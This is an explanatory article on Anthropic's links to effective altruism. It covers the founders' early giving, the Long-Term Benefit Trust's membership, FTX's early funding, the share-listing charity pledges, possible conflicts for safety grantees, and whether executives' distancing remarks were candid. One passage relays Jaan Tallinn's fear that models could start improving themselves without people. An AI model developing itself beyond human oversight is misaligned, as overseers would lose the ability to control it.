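# Anthropic and effective altruism: shared people, early money, public distancing and the dispute over its worth

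## Effective altruism and the people it shares with Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the AI model Claude. A group of former OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei, now chief executive, founded it in 2021. His sister Daniela Amodei is president. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others. Several people who built Anthropic had long ties to the movement, and donors close to it supplied much of the company's first money. Anthropic's leaders now say they are not effective altruists, and people inside and outside the movement disagree about how much the connection still matters.

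Effective altruism took shape as a movement about fifteen years ago. It has no leader, spokesperson or membership list, so whether a given person belongs is often a judgement call. Four organisations matter here. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, studies charities and recommends those that do the most good per dollar. Giving What We Can collects public pledges to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, makes grants, mainly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it and runs its EA Global conferences.

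Effective altruists first focused on charity for the global poor and took up AI later. They tend to rank problems by how much is at stake, how much extra effort would help and how few people already work on them. By these criteria, even a modest chance that AI kills everyone is a pressing problem, especially for longtermists, who also count the people who would have lived in later centuries. Hardly anybody was working on it in the early 2010s. Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many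 years.

People who fear powerful AI may try to stop it or to make sure that careful people are among those building it. Anthropic's founders chose to build it. Several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known, and left amid disagreements over safety. When Anthropic described its governance in 2023, it said that good safety research depends on building frontier models (the most capable in existence at the time) and that commercial success helps pay for them. Effective altruists have argued about that reasoning ever since.

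### What "an EA company" could mean

People who ask whether Anthropic is "an EA company" are often asking different questions. The phrase covers at least five claims:

- Effective altruists funded the company.
- Effective altruists work there, in numbers or in senior posts.
- Effective altruists govern it, meaning that they can choose or remove the people who run it.
- Its leaders decide things by EA reasoning, whatever name they give it.
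- The company calls itself one.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a hospital can take Catholic money and employ Catholic nurses while having a secular board and no cross on its sign.

The claim about the name is easy to settle, since Anthropic does not call itself an EA company. The claim about ideas is the hardest, because people outside EA hold many of the same ideas. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and looking after advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A longtermist could have written that, but so could many people with no connection to longtermism. The company's decision to hire someone to work on the welfare of AI models is a more distinctive sign, since few people outside EA circles had shown much interest in the subject. The evidence about individual people is much firmer.

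### The Amodeis and Amanda Askell

Dario Amodei's interest in effective altruism predates the movement's name. In June 2010, GiveWell's blog published *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, in which he explained how he had decided where to donate $10,000. He was then a graduate student in physics at Princeton. He had been giving to organisations in the developing world since 2006 and had come across GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He called it the most useful resource he had found for deciding where to donate.

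Amodei narrowed the choice to GiveWell's two top-rated health charities. VillageReach improved the logistics of child vaccination, and Stop TB gave governments money for tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant death for about $545 and Stop TB averted a death for between $150 and $750. Those figures are roughly comparable, but Stop TB mostly saved adults. Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, reasoning that adults have deeper experiences and ties to other people. He therefore scored Stop TB as two to three times more cost-effective. Even at $750 a death, counting an adult's death as twice as bad makes Stop TB about one and a half times as cost-effective as VillageReach.

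But he gave all the money to VillageReach. He cared most about execution, meaning everything that a cost-effectiveness estimate assumes will go right. For a vaccine programme, he could list the steps: whether the vaccines reach the clinics, whether they stay cold, whether staff administer them safely, whether there is a plan for extra money and whether anyone measures vaccination rates afterwards. VillageReach had an answer for each, with some gaps. Stop TB handed drugs to governments, which then had to manage diagnosis and repeated treatment through several layers of administration, and he could not see the whole process. At that point he rated the two charities about equal, with perhaps a small edge to VillageReach. He chose VillageReach because of incentives, arguing that a donation is also a vote on what charities should be like, and that funding a small, careful, unglamorous organisation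 would show other charities that careful work attracts donations. He hoped to save 20 children; at $545 each, $10,000 would save about 18.

In the comments under the post, Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who had launched Giving What We Can the year before, objected to weighting adults over infants, since a child who survives goes on to live all the adult years as well. Karnofsky defended Amodei, citing a US Institute of Medicine committee that had judged a death at 20 about twice as bad as an infant's. So in the summer of 2010 a founder of GiveWell, a founder of Giving What We Can and the future head of Anthropic were arguing over how to weigh one life against another. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds this sort of arithmetic "unbecoming" and "alienating". It is what effective altruists do, and Amodei did it well. He also didn't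 base his decision on the headline number alone, which critics of the post tend to leave out.

Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He was later a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, while he shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy. Shultz relays New York Times reporting that other future co-founders of Anthropic also showed a strong interest in EA when they lived together in San Francisco.

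Less is on record about Daniela Amodei. She and her brother both began giving through GiveWell in their twenties. The clearest evidence of her interest in the movement is a line Shultz quotes from the website for her 2017 wedding to Karnofsky, which described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism".

Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who works on Claude's character, was the 67th to sign the pledge. Her doctoral thesis was on infinite ethics, a problem that is hardest for people who compare outcomes by adding up welfare. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many people. Total welfare is infinite whether each life is worth 1 or 2, so the totals cannot show that the second universe is better, even though everyone in it is better off. Askell kept the judgement that it is better by relying on what economists call the Pareto principle, which says that if two worlds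 contain the same people, and some are better off in one of them and nobody is worse off, that one is better. She then proved that this principle, together with a few other modest assumptions, implies that for a vast number of pairs of infinite worlds, neither world is better and the two are not equally good.

Philosophers with no interest in EA also work on such puzzles, so the thesis at most suggests a link to the movement. The pledge is better evidence, and Askell still listed it on her personal website in 2025. For Dario Amodei, the evidence that can be dated is strong up to his years as an adviser and thin after that. A pledge signed more than a decade ago shows what someone believed at the time, but they may have changed their mind since, and the movement has changed a great deal.

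### Holden Karnofsky and the rest of the staff

Karnofsky links the two histories as directly as anyone. After GiveWell, he co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it, first as chief executive and later as co-chief executive. He also served on OpenAI's board for a time. In April 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic as a "member of technical staff". Anthropic did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2025) the following month, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn page. Fortune also reported that he is married to Daniela Amodei.

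He has worked there mainly on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic released it on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed where that would be dangerous.

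According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic argues in its defence that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also argues that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the earlier commitments, considers that strategy of making specific promises a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

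A founder of two of EA's central institutions led the rewriting of Anthropic's rules for handling its most dangerous models, which is stronger evidence of EA's influence than any past pledge. The founder argued for making those rules less binding, contrary to a common assumption among both supporters and critics of EA that more effective altruists inside the company must mean more binding caution.

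Neither Anthropic nor any outside survey appears to have published a figure for how many of the other employees identify with EA. Some employees say openly that they are effective altruists and that many of their colleagues are too. Shultz, who is hostile to the movement, writes that the share listing enriched a group ranging from "out-and-out effective altruists" to the "EA-curious", but gives no count. The company has grown many times over since 2021, so impressions from the early years probably overstate the proportion who identify with EA today.

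### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic gave part of the shareholders' power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

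According to Anthropic, the Trust can remove those directors as well as elect them, and the plan in 2023 was for it to elect a majority of the board within four years. The company must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's board picked the first five. A "failsafe" lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust further powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, approves the choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings.

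The membership has turned over almost completely.

| Date | Trustees |
|---|---|
| 2023, at the start | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson |
| Early 2025 | Bahl, Shah, Robinson |
| Late January 2026 | Shah, Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar |
| November 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs |

All three trustees of early 2025 had some link to EA, and people who say that effective altruists govern Anthropic usually have this period in mind. The links varied greatly in strength. Robinson had the clearest one, as chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation, but he had been a managing director at GiveWell and had spoken at several EA Global conferences. He therefore spent part of his career inside the movement, though this does not prove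 what he believes.

Bahl is the hardest to classify. She runs Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has funded for years. This arguably makes her part of the movement in practice, since her organisation has depended heavily on EA money and won it by meeting EA standards of evidence, and she has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the funders. But she was working in global health before effective altruism existed, and GiveWell chooses charities for their results, not for their directors' views on moral philosophy.

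The second argument is the better one. A grant shows that the funder approves of the charity's work, but it is weak evidence that the charity's head shares the funder's outlook. Dependence on that money would matter if the Trust ever had to decide something that affected GiveWell's interests. But a test that treated funding as proof of belief would count much of the global health field as effective altruists. A fair count for early 2025 is one trustee plainly in the movement, one with a substantial history in it and one whose charity it funded.

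Even so, trustees only choose directors, and those they have chosen come from business and government. In the January announcement that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms (Anthropic, 2026), Shah credited them with helping to appoint Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Using the company's certificate of incorporation, loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that by October 2026 the Trust chose who filled four of the board's seven seats. Hastings held one, Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, held two others, and the fourth was vacant. The board once included an EA professional, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, but he stepped down in May 2024.

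The Trust has since moved the same way. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July; Anthropic (2026) presented him as an authority on how economies react to shocks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the newest appointment in October and listed the other members as Shah, who chairs the Trust, Bernanke, and Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic does not appear to have filled the one empty seat by early December, so these four were the trustees when the shares began trading on 19 November. Shah is the only one of the four who has worked for an EA organisation.

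The share listing also changed how much power a seat on the Trust carries. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for investors, confirms that the Trust elects a majority of the board. It also gives the seven co-founders, through a company they own together, 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and as leaving the Trust in charge only once enough founders have left. If he is right, whether effective altruists govern Anthropic now depends less on the trustees' beliefs than on those of Dario Amodei and the other six co-founders.

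## Early investors, their stakes and the money promised to charity

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, most of it from people in or close to effective altruism. Five years later, the founders and many employees have promised shares worth well over $100 billion to charity, and organisations in the movement hope to receive much of it.

### The first two rounds

In early 2021 Dario Amodei was looking for investors and approached Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the Series A, Anthropic's first large sale of shares to outsiders. It raised $124 million, which Anthropic (2021) said it would spend on research that needed a lot of computing power.

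Tallinn was an obvious person to ask because he had invested early in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He is more a close ally of the movement than a product of it. He has said he invests in AI companies to get a hearing inside them and to take the place of investors who care less about safety. He had doubts about Anthropic early on. In a 2023 interview with Semafor he welcomed a company that focused on safety, but he also called it proliferation and wondered whether anyone should be building such systems.

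Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, invested in the same round. He had donated to OpenAI in its early days but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, and Anthropic looked like a second chance. He was also a board observer for a time, attending meetings without a vote.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, another Series A investor, was a Swiss nonprofit from the part of the EA movement most worried about suffering in the far future. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested but has no close tie to the movement. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in.

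The Series B, in 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it announced the round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also invested. All three were effective altruists. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but the announcement does not mention Moskovitz.

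FTX and Alameda supplied about $500 million of the $580 million, or about 70% of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds. The claim that effective altruists funded the company is therefore true of 2021 and 2022, but not of the years since. Amazon alone has committed up to $33 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the share listing raised $81 billion in a day. The early money mattered so much because it came before Anthropic had a product to sell.

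### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. Both firms went bankrupt within days. Ellison and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

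Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous donor. He had gone into finance to earn money to give away, a career path that leading effective altruists recommended, and his foundation had promised large sums that its grantees never received. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the affair hurt the movement's reputation, but that its ideas are recovering in the technology circles that stand to gain from AI listings. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

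FTX's bankruptcy estate inherited a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic and sold it in 2024 to raise cash for creditors. Augment gives the proceeds as $884 million, but that figure covers only the first of two sales, which together raised about $1.3 billion. The total was more than double what FTX had paid, but a small fraction of what the shares would fetch now. At the offer price, which values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, an 8% stake would be worth $120 billion. Later share issues would have diluted the stake a good deal, but even 2% would be worth $30 billion.

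### What Tallinn and Moskovitz say now

The two best-known surviving backers have both become very rich on paper from Anthropic, and both want it to slow down.

Tallinn's stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). In a BBC interview in early December 2026, he said of training new AI models that "that process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he thinks AI capabilities are growing exponentially because developers increasingly use AI to create further capabilities, and he fears that models could start to improve themselves without people. He would let people keep using existing models while they prepare for the next step. He also considered the Trump administration's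 decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's models a step in the right direction.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, giving up their personal claim to the profits. Their spokesman declined to tell the New York Times which nonprofit. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should all slow down. Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted much of the newspaper's article as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

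His stated motives fit what he had funded for years. His account also implies that he doesn't seem to think his investment kept Anthropic from racing, since he is asking the company to stop. Both men now want governments, or the companies acting together, to impose a restraint that they never had the power to impose as shareholders.

### What the founders and the company have promised

All seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity in Anthropic to philanthropy. Amodei set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026, and the company repeated it in its listing documents. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts their combined holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth about $140 billion, or some 9% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. The pledged 80% is worth about $112 billion.

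Less than a month before the listing, Sataua had valued the same pledge at $79 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. The figure then rose by about 40% without anyone promising or giving more. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and dropped 13% on the second, which cut the pledge's value by about $17 billion. For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

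The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the donations would be made or who would receive them. The founders could keep their pledges without losing control of the company, because each still has a say in how the founders' 50.1% of the votes is cast as long as they hold 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing.

Anthropic also matches employees' donations of shares to charity by adding Class N shares, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as having the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no vote. A match uses no cash, but each new share slightly reduces other shareholders' stakes, so Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats the giving as an expense for investors. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, relays a TechCrunch estimate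 of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matches, which works out to more than two dollars matched for every dollar pledged.

In its October announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its own Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the value rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would hold 7% of the company, and its stake would be worth more than twice as much.

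The fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI. It may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company instead of a registered charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Under this structure, the fund is not independent, because Anthropic decides where the money goes.

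### Pledged, transferred and spent

Headlines tend to add these sums together. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion combines the fund, valued at $80 billion, with the employees' pledges and the matches. It cannot include all of the founders' pledge, which is several times larger than TechCrunch's entire figure for employees.

Very little of this money has reached a charity. Donors still own the shares they have pledged until they transfer them to a charity or a fund. After that they cannot take the shares back, but years may pass before anyone spends the proceeds on vaccines or salaries. Many Anthropic employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts in which the donor gets the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. US law sets no deadline for those grants.

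| Money | Approximate size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Pledged; revocable |
| Employees' donations | $23 billion (estimate) | Mostly pledged; many employees cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company matches | $53 billion (estimate) | Mostly due only as employees give |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at the offer price | Committed, subject to approval; Anthropic keeps control |
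| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | Billions of dollars | Transferred to an undisclosed nonprofit in early 2025 |

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to give faster than earlier generations did, because they believe great danger and great benefits are both close. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, said that giving away very large sums well is hard work.

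### How much will go to effective altruist causes

The founders have not said how much of the money they pledged will go to effective altruist causes. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, recalls that he and Amodei discussed which charitable causes could do the most good on a car journey when they were doctoral students, and Amodei's early donations followed the same thinking. But Amodei's stated reason for the 80% pledge is that concentrated wealth could "break society", a worry that most effective altruists would not put first. At least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US government savings scheme for children, according to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. That scheme is very different from the charities GiveWell recommends. The Public Benefit Fund's only worked example is the effect of AI on jobs.

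Employees are a more likely source of money for the movement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Early employees of a start-up usually get much larger stakes than later ones, so effective altruists probably own a larger share of employees' stock than their share of today's 5,300 staff would suggest.

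EA organisations are preparing for more money. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, saying it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to dominate. Shorb has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects a fair amount of new support for animal advocacy.

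Even a small share of the pledged money would change the movement. If the founders kept their pledge and a tenth of the money went to EA causes, they would receive $11 billion at the offer price, more than Coefficient Giving has directed in its history.

### Whether groups that depend on this money can criticise Anthropic

Some of the recipients would be organisations that study, test or campaign against companies like Anthropic. Critics inside and outside the movement see a conflict of interest, and their argument runs roughly like this:

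1. Many AI safety groups depend on a few donors.
2. Those donors hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares.
3. Criticism that damaged Anthropic would therefore threaten the groups' income.
4. So the groups will hold back, or donors will pass over the ones that don't.

AI safety nonprofits depend on a few donors. Moskovitz is their biggest funder, according to the New York Times article.

It is less clear how much of the donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and he and his wife have not said which nonprofit holds his Anthropic stake. Bass (2026), in a hostile post on X that calls for a Congressional investigation, alleges that it is the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Bass also alleges that the stake grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion some 16 months later, and that it now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.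 Without confirmation from the couple, these allegations are hard to check. Whatever Good Ventures owns, Anthropic shares will make up a growing part of the donors' wealth, because the coming donations from employees will consist largely of Anthropic stock.

Anthropic's share price has a fairly small effect on the income of the groups its shareholders fund. If a foundation holds half its assets in Anthropic shares, and a safety group with a $10 million grant publishes a report that lowers the share price by 10%, the foundation loses 5% of its assets. If it then cuts every grant in proportion, the group loses $500,000. That would hurt, but almost no nonprofit's report will lower the share price of a company this size by 10%. A group that offends its funder, however, can lose the whole $10 million. The danger therefore comes mainly from donors' opinions of Anthropic rather than the value of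 their shares.

Bass's post says that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, is "on Anthropic's payroll". This conflates a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares with a salary from Anthropic. Bass gives no example of METR softening a finding.

Effective altruists have made a more careful version of the argument, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or make threats. Employees who give money away will tend to favour work that makes sense to them. Someone who helps to build Claude can easily see the value of a test that Anthropic might use in its own safety policy, but will probably see less value in a campaign to stop Anthropic from training models. If thousands of donors choose in this way, groups that develop tests will grow and groups that campaign against training will not. The usual comparison is with a research institute that depends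 on a drug company's money. The institute loses some of its ability to report that a drug does not work, even if the company's drugs do work and the researchers are honest.

The biggest donors criticise Anthropic themselves. A group that asks the company to slow down is agreeing with Moskovitz, and Tallinn's moratorium would very likely cut the value of his own shares. For now, this counts heavily against the idea that people's opinions simply follow their portfolios. It counts for less with the money still to come from employees. Moskovitz and Tallinn were rich before Anthropic existed and do not work there, whereas the employees chose to join the company and mostly still believe in it, so they may sincerely find its critics unconvincing.

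People in the field also criticize Anthropic openly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. But former employees and protesters do not necessarily depend on grants, so their openness is little evidence of what a grantee leaves out of a report.

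A fairer test would compare groups that want binding limits on AI companies with groups whose work fits the companies' voluntary policies, and see which grow faster once the new money arrives. Many employees cannot give most of their shares before spring 2027, so the results won't be known for some years.

More funding from other sources would reduce the problem, and governments and older foundations have begun to pay for AI safety work. Separating donors from grantmakers would address it more directly. Donors would give their shares to a fund and have no say over individual grants. Grantmakers with no Anthropic shares and no close relatives at the company would choose the recipients. The fund would also sell the shares on a fixed schedule, so that its budget no longer depended on Anthropic's value. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer achieves only part of this. They no longer profit personally,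 but the nonprofit still gains if the shares rise while it holds them.

Selling early can mean missing later gains, as it did for the FTX estate's creditors. Effective altruists also make a principled case for holding shares, which they call mission hedging. A funder who fears AI will most need money if AI advances quickly, and that is when AI shares should do well. A fund that sold early would be more independent but might have much less money when its work mattered most. A firewall also protects only money already donated, because donors who disliked the fund's grants could give their next shares elsewhere.

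## How Anthropic's leaders describe the connection, and whether they are candid

Anthropic's leaders rarely talk about effective altruism in public, and when they do, they speak briefly and usually play down the connection. Many effective altruists, including some who admire the company, find this evasive.

### What they have said

In July 2023 Dario Amodei said on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", according to Shultz.

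The best-known remarks appeared in a Wired article in March 2025. Daniela Amodei said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She added that she didn't "identify with that terminology" and that it struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

Dario Amodei has kept to his position since. *Scoop*, an Axios article, reports that he has insisted in press interviews that he is not a member of the movement, and links to one in Vanity Fair (Curi and Caputo, 2026). EA has no membership list, so many people who work for EA organisations could say the same without lying. An eNCA photo caption says he denies "any link" to EA, but the article says only that he distances himself from it, and he does not deny a link in any of his quoted remarks.

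The share prospectus of October 2026 adds little about the connection. On its cover page, Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and does not mention EA. By then only one trustee had ever worked for an EA organisation, so there was little connection to mention.

### Labels, ties, impressions and lies

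Someone who says "I'm not an effective altruist" is declining a label, which outsiders may find surprising but can hardly prove wrong. Saying "Effective altruists never funded us" would deny a tie, and anyone could check that claim. A speaker can also mislead by choosing true, or at least arguable, words that leave the listener believing something false. A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

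| Remark | What the speaker is doing | Sense of "EA company" denied |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023: not an effective altruist, but "very sympathetic" | Declining a label, while admitting the sympathy | None; he spoke about himself |
| Daniela Amodei, 2025: doesn't "identify with that terminology" | Declining a label | None; she spoke about herself |
| Daniela Amodei, 2025: "not the expert" | Misleading about how much she knows | None |
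| Daniela Amodei, 2025: "a bit of an outdated term" | Giving an opinion, and a misleading one | None directly |
| Askell, 2025: has met effective altruists there, but EA is "not a theme" | Denying that EA shapes the company; misleading about the staff | Guided by EA ideas; plays down staffed by effective altruists |
| Dario Amodei, by September 2026: not a member | Declining a label | None; he spoke about himself |

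Nobody in the table denies that effective altruists funded Anthropic or sat on the Trust. Only Askell's remark is about the company, and she didn't deny being an effective altruist herself.

### The case against the Wired remarks

Effective altruists responded to the Wired article within days. Some of them borrowed the phrase OpenAI's board had used when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and said that Anthropic was not being consistently candid. Their argument has these steps:

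1. Anthropic has strong ties to EA through its early money, its staff and its Trust.
2. Daniela Amodei and Askell knew about those ties.
3. A reader who knew nothing else would conclude from their words that the ties were slight.
4. Someone who knowingly gives that impression is not being candid, even if every word is defensible.
5. So they were not candid.

The critics also concluded that if the company's leaders are evasive about something small that anyone can look up, there is less reason to believe what they say about dangerous models, which outsiders can barely check.

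The first two steps are hard to dispute. In March 2025 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of three people on the Trust, and Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic two months earlier. Its first stated value was to make decisions that maximise good outcomes for humanity in the long run, which is close to a definition of longtermism.

Defenders mostly disputed the third step. The two women's quotes totaled 44 words, which a journalist had picked from much longer conversations. The same article also reported that Daniela Amodei was married to Karnofsky, that Askell had once been married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and that many early investors had been linked to EA. Anyone who read the whole passage would have known that Anthropic had some connection to the movement.

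That is a good defence of the article, but a weaker one of the people quoted in it. Readers got an accurate picture because the reporter supplied what the speakers left out. Someone who heard only Askell's sentence might suppose that Anthropic, like Google, just happened to employ some effective altruists.

Others replied that the ties were old and that EA had changed. Dario Amodei signed his pledge more than a decade ago, and some early signatories have since lost patience with the movement. That reply fits Amodei and may fully explain why he declines the label, but it doesn't apply to the Trust or Karnofsky's job, which were both current when Wired went to press.

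A third group held that declining an identity is not deceit, since plenty of people avoid labels because they don't want to defend everything that others do under the same name. They are right, so there is no basis for complaint about Daniela Amodei's second remark or her brother's. But this doesn't resolve the stronger complaint, which was about the past and the company, because a person can decline the label and still describe the history accurately.

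The most useful reply came from an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do. The employee thought the quotations gave a fairly misleading picture in isolation, and would not have said them. This admission carries more weight than the critics' anger because the employee has every reason to defend the company. The employee considered Anthropic far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, but far less than actual EA organisations. They also sympathised with the speakers, because a reporter who searches someone's public statements for the most damning line will usually find one.

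Some effective altruists were puzzled that anyone was surprised, because Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion and executives of companies that size nearly always talk this way. Even if they do, talking this way can still be evasive. One of these effective altruists said the surprise suggests that many in the movement had expected shared values to protect people from the usual effects of money and power, and that they had little reason to expect this after FTX.

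A harder objection is that one awkward interview does not establish a policy. In March 2025 the critics were guessing when they wrote that the company had deliberately decided to distance itself from EA. Daniela Amodei had volunteered on another podcast that her brother was a very early fan of GiveWell, and Askell still displayed her pledge on her website. Both would be surprising if the company were trying to conceal its ties. The guess is more plausible now, since Curi and Caputo report as fact that Anthropic "has been working to distance itself" from EA, though they do not describe any instruction or plan.

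The strongest criticism of the Wired remarks is that a candid answer would have been easy. "A lot of people here are effective altruists, but the company isn't an EA organisation" would have been about as long as Askell's answer, declined the label just as firmly, and given readers a more accurate idea of the staff.

Her claim that EA is not a theme depends partly on what counts as a theme. EA wasn't an official one, but whether it was an unofficial one is harder to say. Shultz cites the writer Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees before the share listing and found that when they talked about the listing, they most often discussed where to allocate the stock in their charitable accounts. He takes this as a sign of EA. People give to charity for many reasons, but giving isn't what staff at most technology companies discuss when they are about to become rich.

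### "I'm not the expert"

Daniela Amodei's first remark caused the sharpest argument, and several effective altruists called it a lie. Her husband co-founded two of the movement's main institutions, and the couple's 2017 wedding website described them both as excited about EA. One critic guessed that she would easily beat him in a quiz about EA.

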